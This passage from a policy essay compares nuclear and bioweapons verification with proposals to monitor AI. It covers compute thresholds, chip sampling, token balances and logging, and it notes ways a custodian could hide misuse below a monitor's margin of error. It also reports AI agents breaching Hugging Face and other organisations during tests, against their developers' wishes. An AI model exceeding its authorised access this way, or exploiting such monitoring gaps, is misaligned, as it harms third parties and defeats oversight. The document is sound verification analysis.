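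Amounts are also a poor guide to purpose. A vaccine manufacturer may need to grow a dangerous organism in large volumes, using equipment and skills that a weapons programme could also use. Defensive laboratories study the same organisms to develop treatments and detectors. A large stock may therefore serve a peaceful purpose, and a weapons programme may need only a small amount to start.

Companies also feared that inspectors would reveal their production methods or take valuable strains. A sample from a biological production facility can contain a living copy of the product, so even an honest inspectorate would have to guard its samples closely. Governments had a similar worry about their biodefense laboratories, whose records may show which diseases a country is least prepared for.

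Cold War politics also mattered. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and many governments doubted their military value, which made a ban without inspections easier to accept. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. It then signed the treaty and ran a very large secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. An agreed number of grams would probably not have exposed that programme, because inspectors would also have needed to find and enter the hidden sites.

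### The failure of 2001 and the talks in 2026

In 1994 the member states gave a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, a mandate to strengthen the treaty. Over the next several years its members drafted a protocol that provided for declarations, visits and investigations. The draft based what a state had to declare mainly on types of facility and work, such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, so it largely avoided the problem of weighing organisms.

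The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats but would put defensive research and commercial secrets at risk. That December it proposed ending the group's mandate, and the member states suspended their review conference for a year. The two American objections are hard to meet together, because inspectors who see less are less likely to expose secrets but also less likely to find violations. Any agreement on inspecting a scientific AI would probably face the same trade-off.

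The member states returned to verification in a formal negotiating process only in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the treaty. CBW Events, which reports on the meetings, observed at the time that the states remained far apart, with some calling for negotiations and others resisting them. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the group's mandate, which allows it to consider legally binding measures but requires consensus. The new mandate also leaves the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate in place, so the states have never formally settled the dispute of 2001.

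In August 2026, more than fifty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, its members were close to agreeing to discuss amounts. At the working group's ninth session that month, the US delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of the week, delegations had agreed on most of the topics that a future group on verification would discuss. An automatic transcript published by the United Nations records the Dutch facilitator describing one of them as "agents and toxins, including quantities".

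Even that agreement could fall through, because delegations can withdraw their consent to any part of the draft report until they adopt the whole. The treaty's support staff calculated that delegations had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft in formal or informal talks. The tenth session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, is the last before the mandate expires. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warns that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

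CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. A ban can discourage governments without a detection goal, but the Soviet case shows how badly it can fail when a government is willing to cheat.

### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

The most successful use of a quantity test in biology was made outside the treaty. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq admitted only to a small programme of defensive biological research. The inspectors had little hope of measuring how much biological agent Iraq had made, so they examined the growth medium it had needed to buy.

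Microbes grow on a nutrient mixture called growth medium, which hospitals use in small amounts to diagnose infections. With help from supplier countries, the commission established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, mostly in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for its hospitals, but the inspectors found that the hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted nearly two centuries, and growth medium keeps for only a few years. Much of it had also arrived in large drums, although hospitals normally buy it in small packs.

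The inspectors could locate about 22 of the 39 tonnes, which left about 17 unaccounted for. Hospitals using 200 kilograms a year would have consumed 1.4 tonnes in seven years. Even if the inspectors had underestimated hospital use by a factor of five, the total would have been 7 tonnes, less than half of what was missing. They therefore didn't need precise measurements to detect a gap this large.

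In April 1995 the commission told the Security Council that Iraq had failed to account for the medium and that there was a high risk it had used some of it to make biological weapons. On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk for an offensive programme, but denied having put them into weapons. It withdrew that denial in August, after Husayn Kamil defected. The July admission came before the defection, so it can be partly attributed to the commission's finding about the missing medium. Iraq also wanted the UN to lift economic sanctions, and the commission's findings were an obstacle to that.

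The calculation in effect applied the test in Article I, whether a quantity had a peaceful justification, to an ingredient instead of a germ. It worked because the inspectors had import records that Iraq didn't control and because legitimate use was tiny. If Iraq had had a large pharmaceutical industry that used 39 tonnes of medium a year, it would have used 273 tonnes over seven years, and a 10 per cent error in estimating its needs would have been about 27 tonnes. The missing 17 tonnes could easily have gone undetected within that error, just as 8 kilograms of plutonium can at Rokkasho.

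Inspectors never fully accounted for the missing medium, and before the 2003 invasion they and Western governments used the missing amount to estimate how much biological agent Iraq might still have. American-led investigators found no stocks after the invasion and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed what remained of them in 1991. The missing medium had been good evidence that Iraq had once run a programme, but poor evidence that weapons still existed twelve years later.

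### Copying an answer

For accounting, the most important similarity between an AI's answer and a culture is that anyone who has a copy can easily make another and keep the original. If the vault held 500 answers instead of 500 cans and someone had copied eight, an inspector who checked all 500 would find every one in its place. A material balance would also miss the copying, because copying doesn't reduce the closing inventory and so adds nothing to MUF.

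A state that removes 1 kilogram of plutonium eight times has a significant quantity, but a weapons team learns no more from eight copies of an answer than from one. Different answers can accumulate, though, if each solves another part of a problem.

Copying therefore rules out a quantity goal based on the stock of answers. It is a much weaker objection to a goal based on the questions the custodian asks the AI, because the system has to produce each answer before anyone can copy it. An inspector could try to measure that production directly or through an input, as the UN did in Iraq, and the obvious input is computing time. But an honest custodian might use so much computing time that a small misuse would be hard to see.

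A culture multiplies by itself given warmth and nutrients, but an answer about biology has no effect until someone obtains materials and carries out laboratory work, which takes time and may fail. That delay plays a similar role to the conversion time for nuclear material. It also gives inspectors another chance to detect misuse, since a laboratory has to buy equipment and supplies.

The delay may be short. A very good answer might spare a team months of failed experiments, and researchers have only begun to measure such effects in trials that compare people working with and without AI. Some weapons may not require a laboratory stage. If a custodian asked the system to help design a cyberweapon, the answer might be most of a working program, which could leave very little time for detection.

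## Proposals to count AI computation

Most proposals for verifying agreements on AI rely on counting computation. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform in huge numbers to train and run models.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the most capable models need enormous amounts of computation, and the chips that supply it are physical objects in large data centres. Governments can count the chips and restrict their sale, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. AI chips are scarce, expensive and fairly easy to find, and governments chose nuclear material for safeguards partly for these reasons.

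### What the training thresholds rest on

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as assessing the model for serious risks, though it can try to show that its model is an exception. As with the declaration thresholds in the chemical treaty, exceeding this threshold is not forbidden. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes training thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk.

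The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit anyone from using more than 10^24 operations to train a new model or more than 10^23 to modify an existing one. Inspectors would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations, a number that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about a week.

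The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, is based on an estimate of how much might be enough to make a weapon. Neither the EU's threshold nor MIRI's has a comparable basis. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its figure is a guess about a model's rank rather than the harm it could do. MIRI's draft sets its limit slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Models of that size existed and none was a superintelligence, which suggests that computation near the limit is not enough to create the danger the limit is meant to prevent.

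The proposals differ widely because there is no agreed estimate of what a given amount of computation can produce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. The limits above which training would be illegal range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of 1,000. By comparison, the IAEA's and the US Department of Energy's figures for plutonium differ by a factor of two.

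Two of the four proposals also limit processing speed. One allows up to 10^20 operations a second and prohibits training runs above 10^27 operations. A developer that kept to the speed limit would need at least 116 days to reach the prohibited total. The other sets the same total but allows only a tenth of the speed, so the minimum is more than three years. These periods are the proposals' closest equivalent to a conversion time, because they are how long inspectors have to notice a run.

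The thresholds will also go out of date as training methods improve. Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, that a training run within the limit could eventually produce the result the limit was meant to prevent. Some models also gain abilities without new training when they spend more computation on each answer. MIRI would restrict research into better algorithms and let the treaty's technical staff revise the thresholds. The IAEA has hardly changed its table of SQs in forty years, but a table of training thresholds might need revision every year or two.

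### How many chips to inspect

To enforce a threshold, inspectors need to detect runs that exceed it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and detailed method that resembles the IAEA's sampling of sealed cans. Software built into each chip would record, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer would have to account for each fingerprint with a record of the training.

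Suppose a developer owns C chips and an illegal run uses k of them. A chip drawn at random gives the run away if it took part and recorded a fingerprint, which has probability q × k/C, where q is the chance that a participating chip recorded at least one. For a run that lasts as long as the interval between inspections, the number of chips to inspect is:

n = log(β) / log(1 − q × k/C)

As before, β is the accepted chance of missing the violation. The number of participating chips depends on the size and length of the run:

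k = operations in the run / (operations per chip per day × days)

The table applies Shavit's assumptions to a developer with 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and records a fingerprint once every ten days on average, which makes q about 95 per cent over a month. Inspectors visit monthly and want a 90 per cent chance of detection.

| Limit on training, in operations | Chips needed to do that much in 30 days | Chips to inspect each month |
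|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 38,580 | 6 |
| 10^25 | 3,858 | 62 |
| 10^24 | 386 | 627 |
| 10^23 | 39 | 6,280 |

A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many inspections. The method guarantees this chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from the first, legal part of a run is not evidence of a violation.

A developer would gain little by using fewer chips for longer. If it spread 10^25 operations over 300 days, it would need only 386 chips at a time, but inspectors would have ten monthly chances to find one of them. They would need to inspect 63 chips a month instead of 62.

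Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 operations would take 232 inspectors, if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same calculation, monitoring for runs at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would take more than 2,000. The IAEA would also need more inspectors if it lowered the significant quantity, though a rich AI industry might find it easier to pay for them.

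### Information or warning

Shavit's sampling is designed to reveal a training run within a set period after it ends, such as a month. Daley considers this too late if the developer has already copied the finished model. He writes that detection at that point "provides information, not a warning". The US Congress drew the same distinction in 1978 when it asked for warning early enough to act on.

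A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at half their full speed would complete 10^25 operations in a little over two days. Monthly inspections would leave other governments no time to interrupt the run, just as they would be too slow at a large enrichment plant. Shavit suggests setting the inspectors' threshold at a fraction of the real limit and sampling continuously. To raise the alarm when a run was a tenth complete, inspectors would have to check roughly ten times as many chips, and even then a two-day run would leave them only hours.

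Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance. He expects governments to argue over how much uncertainty to accept, as they did in 1963 during talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists had proposed neither number. The ban that followed did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

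### Declared uses, declared machines and hidden ones

Sampling chips covers only part of the task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework and divides the work similarly. Inspectors would check that developers had described their declared uses accurately and that those uses obeyed the rules. They would also look for undeclared uses of declared clusters, which are groups of connected chips, and for undeclared data centres. As with acquisition paths, a cheat would choose whichever of these routes the inspectors checked least well.

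The paper, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, proposes six largely independent ways to do all this:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as electric power
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. The technical methods still have weaknesses that a determined state could probably exploit, and the paper lists the research needed to fix them.

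Hidden data centres are the closest parallel to Iraq's undeclared plants. Baker (2023) nevertheless argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control. A large data centre needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so its owner would have to hide purchases and power use as well as a building. A single copy of a scientific AI might run on far fewer chips and so be harder to find.

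Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI versions of 24 IAEA tools, both for developing models and for computation. She asked whether each tool was technically possible, which institutions and governments it would need, and how soon it could start. She gives ratings for three examples:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
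| Open-source database | Public collection of company announcements, research papers, chip shipments and news | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reporting | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents and results of safety tests | Medium, because developers would have to agree |
| Inventory lists | Confidential lists of all the hardware in a data centre | Low, because a central body would need the power to demand them |

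These ratings describe how easily someone could introduce each tool, not how much misuse it would reveal. The database could help locate an undeclared data centre, but it would not record the questions a custodian asked in private. Inventory lists, the closest of the three to nuclear accounting, have the lowest rating. Even a perfect list would show how many chips the custodian had but not how it used them.

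### A balance for answers

The custodian of a scientific AI already has a trained model and can misuse it by asking it questions, which takes very little computation. A language model produces text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Four tokens make roughly three English words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a common rule of thumb is that each token takes two operations for every parameter the model uses.

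A training threshold is no use for detecting a weapons project that misuses a guarded scientific AI, because the project would need too little computation. Suppose the AI has a trillion parameters and produces 10 billion tokens a month, and that a weapons project would use 2 million of them, about the length of fifteen long books. The project would take 4 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 at full speed could perform in just over an hour. This total is 1/2,500 of the amount at which MIRI would start to monitor training. All the AI's answers for a month would take 2 × 10^22 operations, a fiftieth of MIRI's limit for training a new model.

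An inspector could instead try to close a balance each month:

unlogged tokens = estimated production − tokens in the log

The estimate would come from chip time or power use. If its standard deviation, σ, is 1 per cent of production, or 100 million tokens, then the smallest detectable unlogged use is about 329 million tokens by the 3.29σ rule used for fuel plants. A project of 2 million tokens would raise the chance of an alarm from 5.0 to 5.2 per cent, so the inspector would almost always miss it.

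| σ as a share of production | Smallest detectable unlogged use | Number of 2-million-token projects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,645 million tokens | 822 |
| 1% | 329 million tokens | 164 |
| 0.1% | 33 million tokens | 16 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 million tokens | 1.6 |

The inspector would need a σ of about 0.006 per cent to detect a single project. Even a σ of 1 per cent may be optimistic. Baker and colleagues explain that there is no simple way to deduce from outside measurements how much a chip has computed. A chip may do from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the work it is capable of, depending on the task and the software. The training speed of Meta's Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

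One method in the paper compares the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared work would have taken with efficient software. An honest custodian with slow software would then seem to have unexplained hours. If the inspector allowed for slow software, a dishonest custodian could use the allowance to hide undeclared work.

More frequent balances would help more than they do at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium remains in the pipes when a balance is closed, because a computer has no such leftover material. If the inspector closed the balance every hour, about 14 million tokens would pass between balances and the smallest detectable use would fall to 457,000 tokens. The inspector would then notice a project that used its 2 million tokens within an hour. But the inspector would also get about 36 false alarms a month, and a project that spread its 2 million tokens over the whole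 month would use only about 2,800 an hour, which is again 0.02σ.

A smaller legitimate workload would make misuse easier to detect. At a σ of 1 per cent, the smallest detectable use at a facility that produced 60 million tokens a month would be about 2 million tokens. UN inspectors had a similar advantage in Iraq, where hospitals needed so little growth medium that 17 missing tonnes stood out. A custodian that wanted outsiders to trust it could accept a low limit on its total use, but it would have to give up much of the AI's value to science.

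Counting computation is therefore useful for detecting violations that are large compared with honest use, such as a prohibited training run or a hidden cluster of thousands of chips. It cannot reveal a few harmful answers from a busy machine. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and acknowledge that small uses could fall within the sensors' margins of error. Whistleblowers may not report small misuse either, since it needs few participants.

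### Replacing the estimate with an exact record

In the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, similarly argues that total training computation and the split between training and use reveal too little. He considers the secret use of a permitted model for a prohibited purpose the hardest violation to detect. A custodian who misused the guarded AI would be committing this violation.

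His solution is to record everything that enters and leaves the machines. Devices called network taps would copy the traffic and compute a hash of each piece, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the custodian would keep the readable text. Later the inspector could pick hashes at random and demand the text behind them. Inside a sealed computing room at the custodian's site, equipment trusted by each side would check that the text matched the hash, repeat the AI's computation and screen the result for prohibited uses. Only a short verdict would leave the room, which would ease the fear of espionage. Daley expects that fear to limit inspectors' access.

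This kind of logging is tamper-evident, so a custodian could still delete or change a record but could not hide having done so. If the custodian left a session out of its log, the inspector would hold a hash with no matching text. The balance would no longer depend on an estimate with a 1 per cent error, and in principle the inspector could detect a single missing answer.

Two difficulties would remain even if the taps worked perfectly. First, someone would still have to judge whether an answer served a weapons project, and Cankaya lists as an open problem whether AI programs could do this screening reliably. Second, the record is complete only if no information leaves the machines by another route. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second, which may be adequate for a treaty on large-scale AI but would be far too loose for the project in the example. At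 about 32 bits a token, that project's 2 million tokens a month come to about 25 bits a second, so the inspector would need a limit at least forty times lower than one kilobit per second.

Parts of the system already exist. Stock exchanges use network taps to keep timestamped records of their traffic, and many chips have security features that can confirm which software they are running. But Cankaya presents the full design as a draft for others to criticise. He knows of no commercial device that computes hashes quickly enough with the minimal hardware he wants, and nobody has yet built the hard-wired filter that would remove hidden signals from the traffic. Engineers would also have to learn which mismatches come from ordinary faults, or honest custodians would face accusations whenever a component failed.

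The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether built-in hardware checks could ever work between rival states. The most optimistic thought the checks would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought they were impossible.

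## What AI developers measure now: how much help matters and how soon misuse is noticed

The weapons project that used 2 million tokens a month was an invented example. To set a real quantity goal, an inspector would need to know how much that many tokens could help a weapons team. AI developers call this help uplift, meaning how much using an AI increases a person's or group's ability to complete a task. They estimate uplift before they release a model. After release, they watch for misuse and sometimes publish reports of the incidents they find. The uplift estimates are the closest thing anyone has to a significant quantity (SQ) for AI, and the incident reports give some idea of how soon misuse is noticed.

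### Thresholds for models, not for amounts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's thresholds are more general. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two levels the company uses.

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do |
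|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of that kind |
| OpenAI, High | Amplify existing pathways to severe harm |
| OpenAI, Critical | Introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm |

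For CB-2, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Mythos 5.1 had fallen short of CB-2 because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of these weaknesses.

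None of the four thresholds specifies an amount of use. A model with CB-1 capabilities has them regardless of how many questions a customer asks it. In this respect the thresholds resemble the IAEA's division of nuclear material into direct-use and indirect-use, which depends on what a state could do with the material. But the IAEA's table also lists quantities in kilograms, and the developers have no equivalent measure for amount of use.

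Developers have not needed one. A developer has to decide whether to release a model and with which protections, so it needs to judge the model as a whole. Someone inspecting a custodian would already assume that the AI is dangerous and would want to know how much misuse to look for.

The reasoning behind the SQ and CB-1 is similar, though, because both concern a possibility that nobody can rule out. Anthropic adopted stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. It called this a precaution and did not claim to have shown that the model would help them.

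Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 is also less certain than a yes-or-no threshold suggests. Its *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) found that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this finding "much less clear" than for previous models. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one is met only if a model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a specialist. Unlike Anthropic, which revised its own threshold, a state under IAEA safeguards cannot rewrite the SQ for its own plants.

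### Scores that do not add up

Part of the evidence on CB-2 comes from specialists who work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and then score its help from 0 to 4. This is the closest Anthropic comes to measuring how much uplift the model provides.

| Score | Help given |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
| 1 | A basic summary of published work, as from a junior specialist |
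| 2 | Specific information that saves an expert meaningful time |
| 3 | Detailed guidance, as from a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare and crucial insights, as from a world-leading expert |

The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third thought it was a very weak assistant and gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

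The scale ranks kinds of help but does not measure how much of each a user received. An inspector who finds 3 kilograms of plutonium missing in March and 5 in June can report a loss of 8 kilograms. But two scenarios that each score 2 do not add up to a 4, and a hundred of them might not either. Expert time saved could be added up, but the scale does not record it in hours.

The chemists' ratings of the same model also differed by most of the length of the scale, though some of that may reflect the scenarios they chose. An instrument with that much spread would be useless for nuclear material accounting, and with so few specialists, a different panel might have changed the result. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, also points out how much Anthropic's conclusion depends on labour-intensive human tests.

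Another exercise came closer to the CB-2 question. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

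Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so there was no comparison group to test that opinion against. The teams also produced only plans, which nobody had to carry out in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial can provide the missing comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far to test uplift in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience each had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training and a list of objectives, but no protocols and no help from staff.

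The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference of one person is no evidence that AI made participants perform worse, and so few people succeeded in either group that the result is not good evidence that AI failed to help.

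Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the tasks, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate they observed, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An IAEA inspector would recognise the problem, because a test with little chance of detecting something can find nothing even when it is there.

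Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or even modestly lowered the chance of success, but it probably did not triple it. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without.

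How much danger a multiplier of 1.42 adds depends on the user's chance of success without help. If a person has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task, it adds 21 percentage points. If the chance is 1 per cent, it adds less than half a point. A quantity goal for uplift would therefore vary by user, whereas the safeguards goal of 8 kilograms of plutonium is the same for every country.

The trial also provides rare evidence on whether more use means more uplift. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. Even the heaviest user therefore averaged less than 0.8 million a month, well below the 2 million a month in the invented weapons project. Within the AI group, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and uplift.

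The finding is only weak evidence against goals expressed in tokens, because nobody assigned participants a number of tokens, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. The estimate was also imprecise. Each step up in use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a substantial effect or none. To find out how uplift grows with use, researchers would have to set usage limits at random, for example by giving some participants ten questions a day and others a thousand.

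### Why the result does not carry over

A custodian that misused a scientific AI would give the work to experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that their novice participants often could not recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, and an expert can do both. The models often suggested the wrong materials for one task. A trained biologist might have corrected these suggestions in minutes, or might not have needed help with that step. Uplift for experts could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.42, and we cannot tell which from the trial.

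The models used in the trial are also out of date. For the first four weeks, participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. A year later, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions for which the expert average was 0.22. But such scores are poor evidence of how much a model helps with laboratory work, because models had already beaten experts on similar tests before the 2025 trial, and the novices who used them gained little.

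Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do. The trial was easier than a real project because it left out work such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into a single process, but harder because the participants lacked expertise. No comparable randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

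The plutonium figure depends on the metal's physical properties, which have not changed since 1977. An equivalent figure for AI would need a new trial for each generation of models and each kind of user. The 2025 trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. By then, the developers had replaced the models used in it. Testing experts on weapons-related work would also raise security problems, so the results most useful for setting a goal may be the least likely to become public.

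### How long misuse went unnoticed

Time is easier to measure than uplift because it already has a unit. A timeliness goal covers the period from the start of misuse to its detection, and at least some of these dates are known for several incidents in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations by a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and investigated it over the next ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying those affected. It made the case public on 13 November.

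In the Hugging Face case, the misbehaving users were OpenAI's own AI agents. During an internal test in July 2026, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the intrusion to 11 July. Hugging Face detected and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack but recognised its own part in it only on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

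Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In another case, involving Australia's Medicare portal, the access happened on 18 June and was discovered in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

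| Case | Start | Developer aware | Disclosure | Start to awareness | Start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Before mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | – | More than 8 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September, to the government | 44–74 days | 84 days |
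| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | At most 120 days | Up to 120 days |

The IAEA's one-month detection deadline for separated plutonium would be of little use for misuse that can do its damage over a weekend. By that standard, OpenAI's nine days would count as a success and the Medicare case as a failure. But nine days was too slow for Hugging Face, which had already cancelled the stolen credentials when OpenAI offered to help on 20 July.

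The nine-day figure also depends on which events mark the start and end of the count. If Axios is right that OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the breach, then a person or system there had recorded evidence of trouble long before anyone understood it. A timeliness goal has to specify whether detection means a system has logged a warning or a responsible person has acted on it.

None of these cases involves a custodian that deliberately misused its own AI. The spies were customers, whom Anthropic had reason to stop, and in the tests the agents acted against their developers' wishes. In at least the Hugging Face case, the developer also had outside help, because the victim raised the alarm. If a custodian asked its AI for help with a weapon, no outside company would find an intruder on its servers. The delays in the table are therefore probably shorter than an outside inspector should expect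 in such a case.

Any list of this kind also leaves out undiscovered cases, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 misuse projects begin on the same day, and on every later day each undiscovered project has a 1 in 300 chance of discovery. The average delay before discovery would be 300 days. But a list compiled after 90 days would include only about 26 projects, with an average delay of 43 days, and would omit the other 74, which would still be running.

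For the same reason, a count of detected cases can't provide a detection probability. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reports that unnamed users had sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic caught these users, but nobody can tell what share it catches without knowing how many others tried.

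### False alarms from misuse filters

Developers detect much of this misuse with classifiers, smaller AI systems that label requests and answers as acceptable or suspicious. As with nuclear inspections, a classifier's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports a preliminary test of a classifier that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. At first sight, this is better than an inspection of a plutonium store, where the IAEA's high setting aims for 90 per cent.

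However, the test used only a few hundred artificial prompts. Anthropic reports that 96.2 per cent of labels were correct. If every error was a missed weapons question, about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been weapons questions, a higher share than any ordinary service would see. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 81 would have been harmless. With zero false alarms in 81 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

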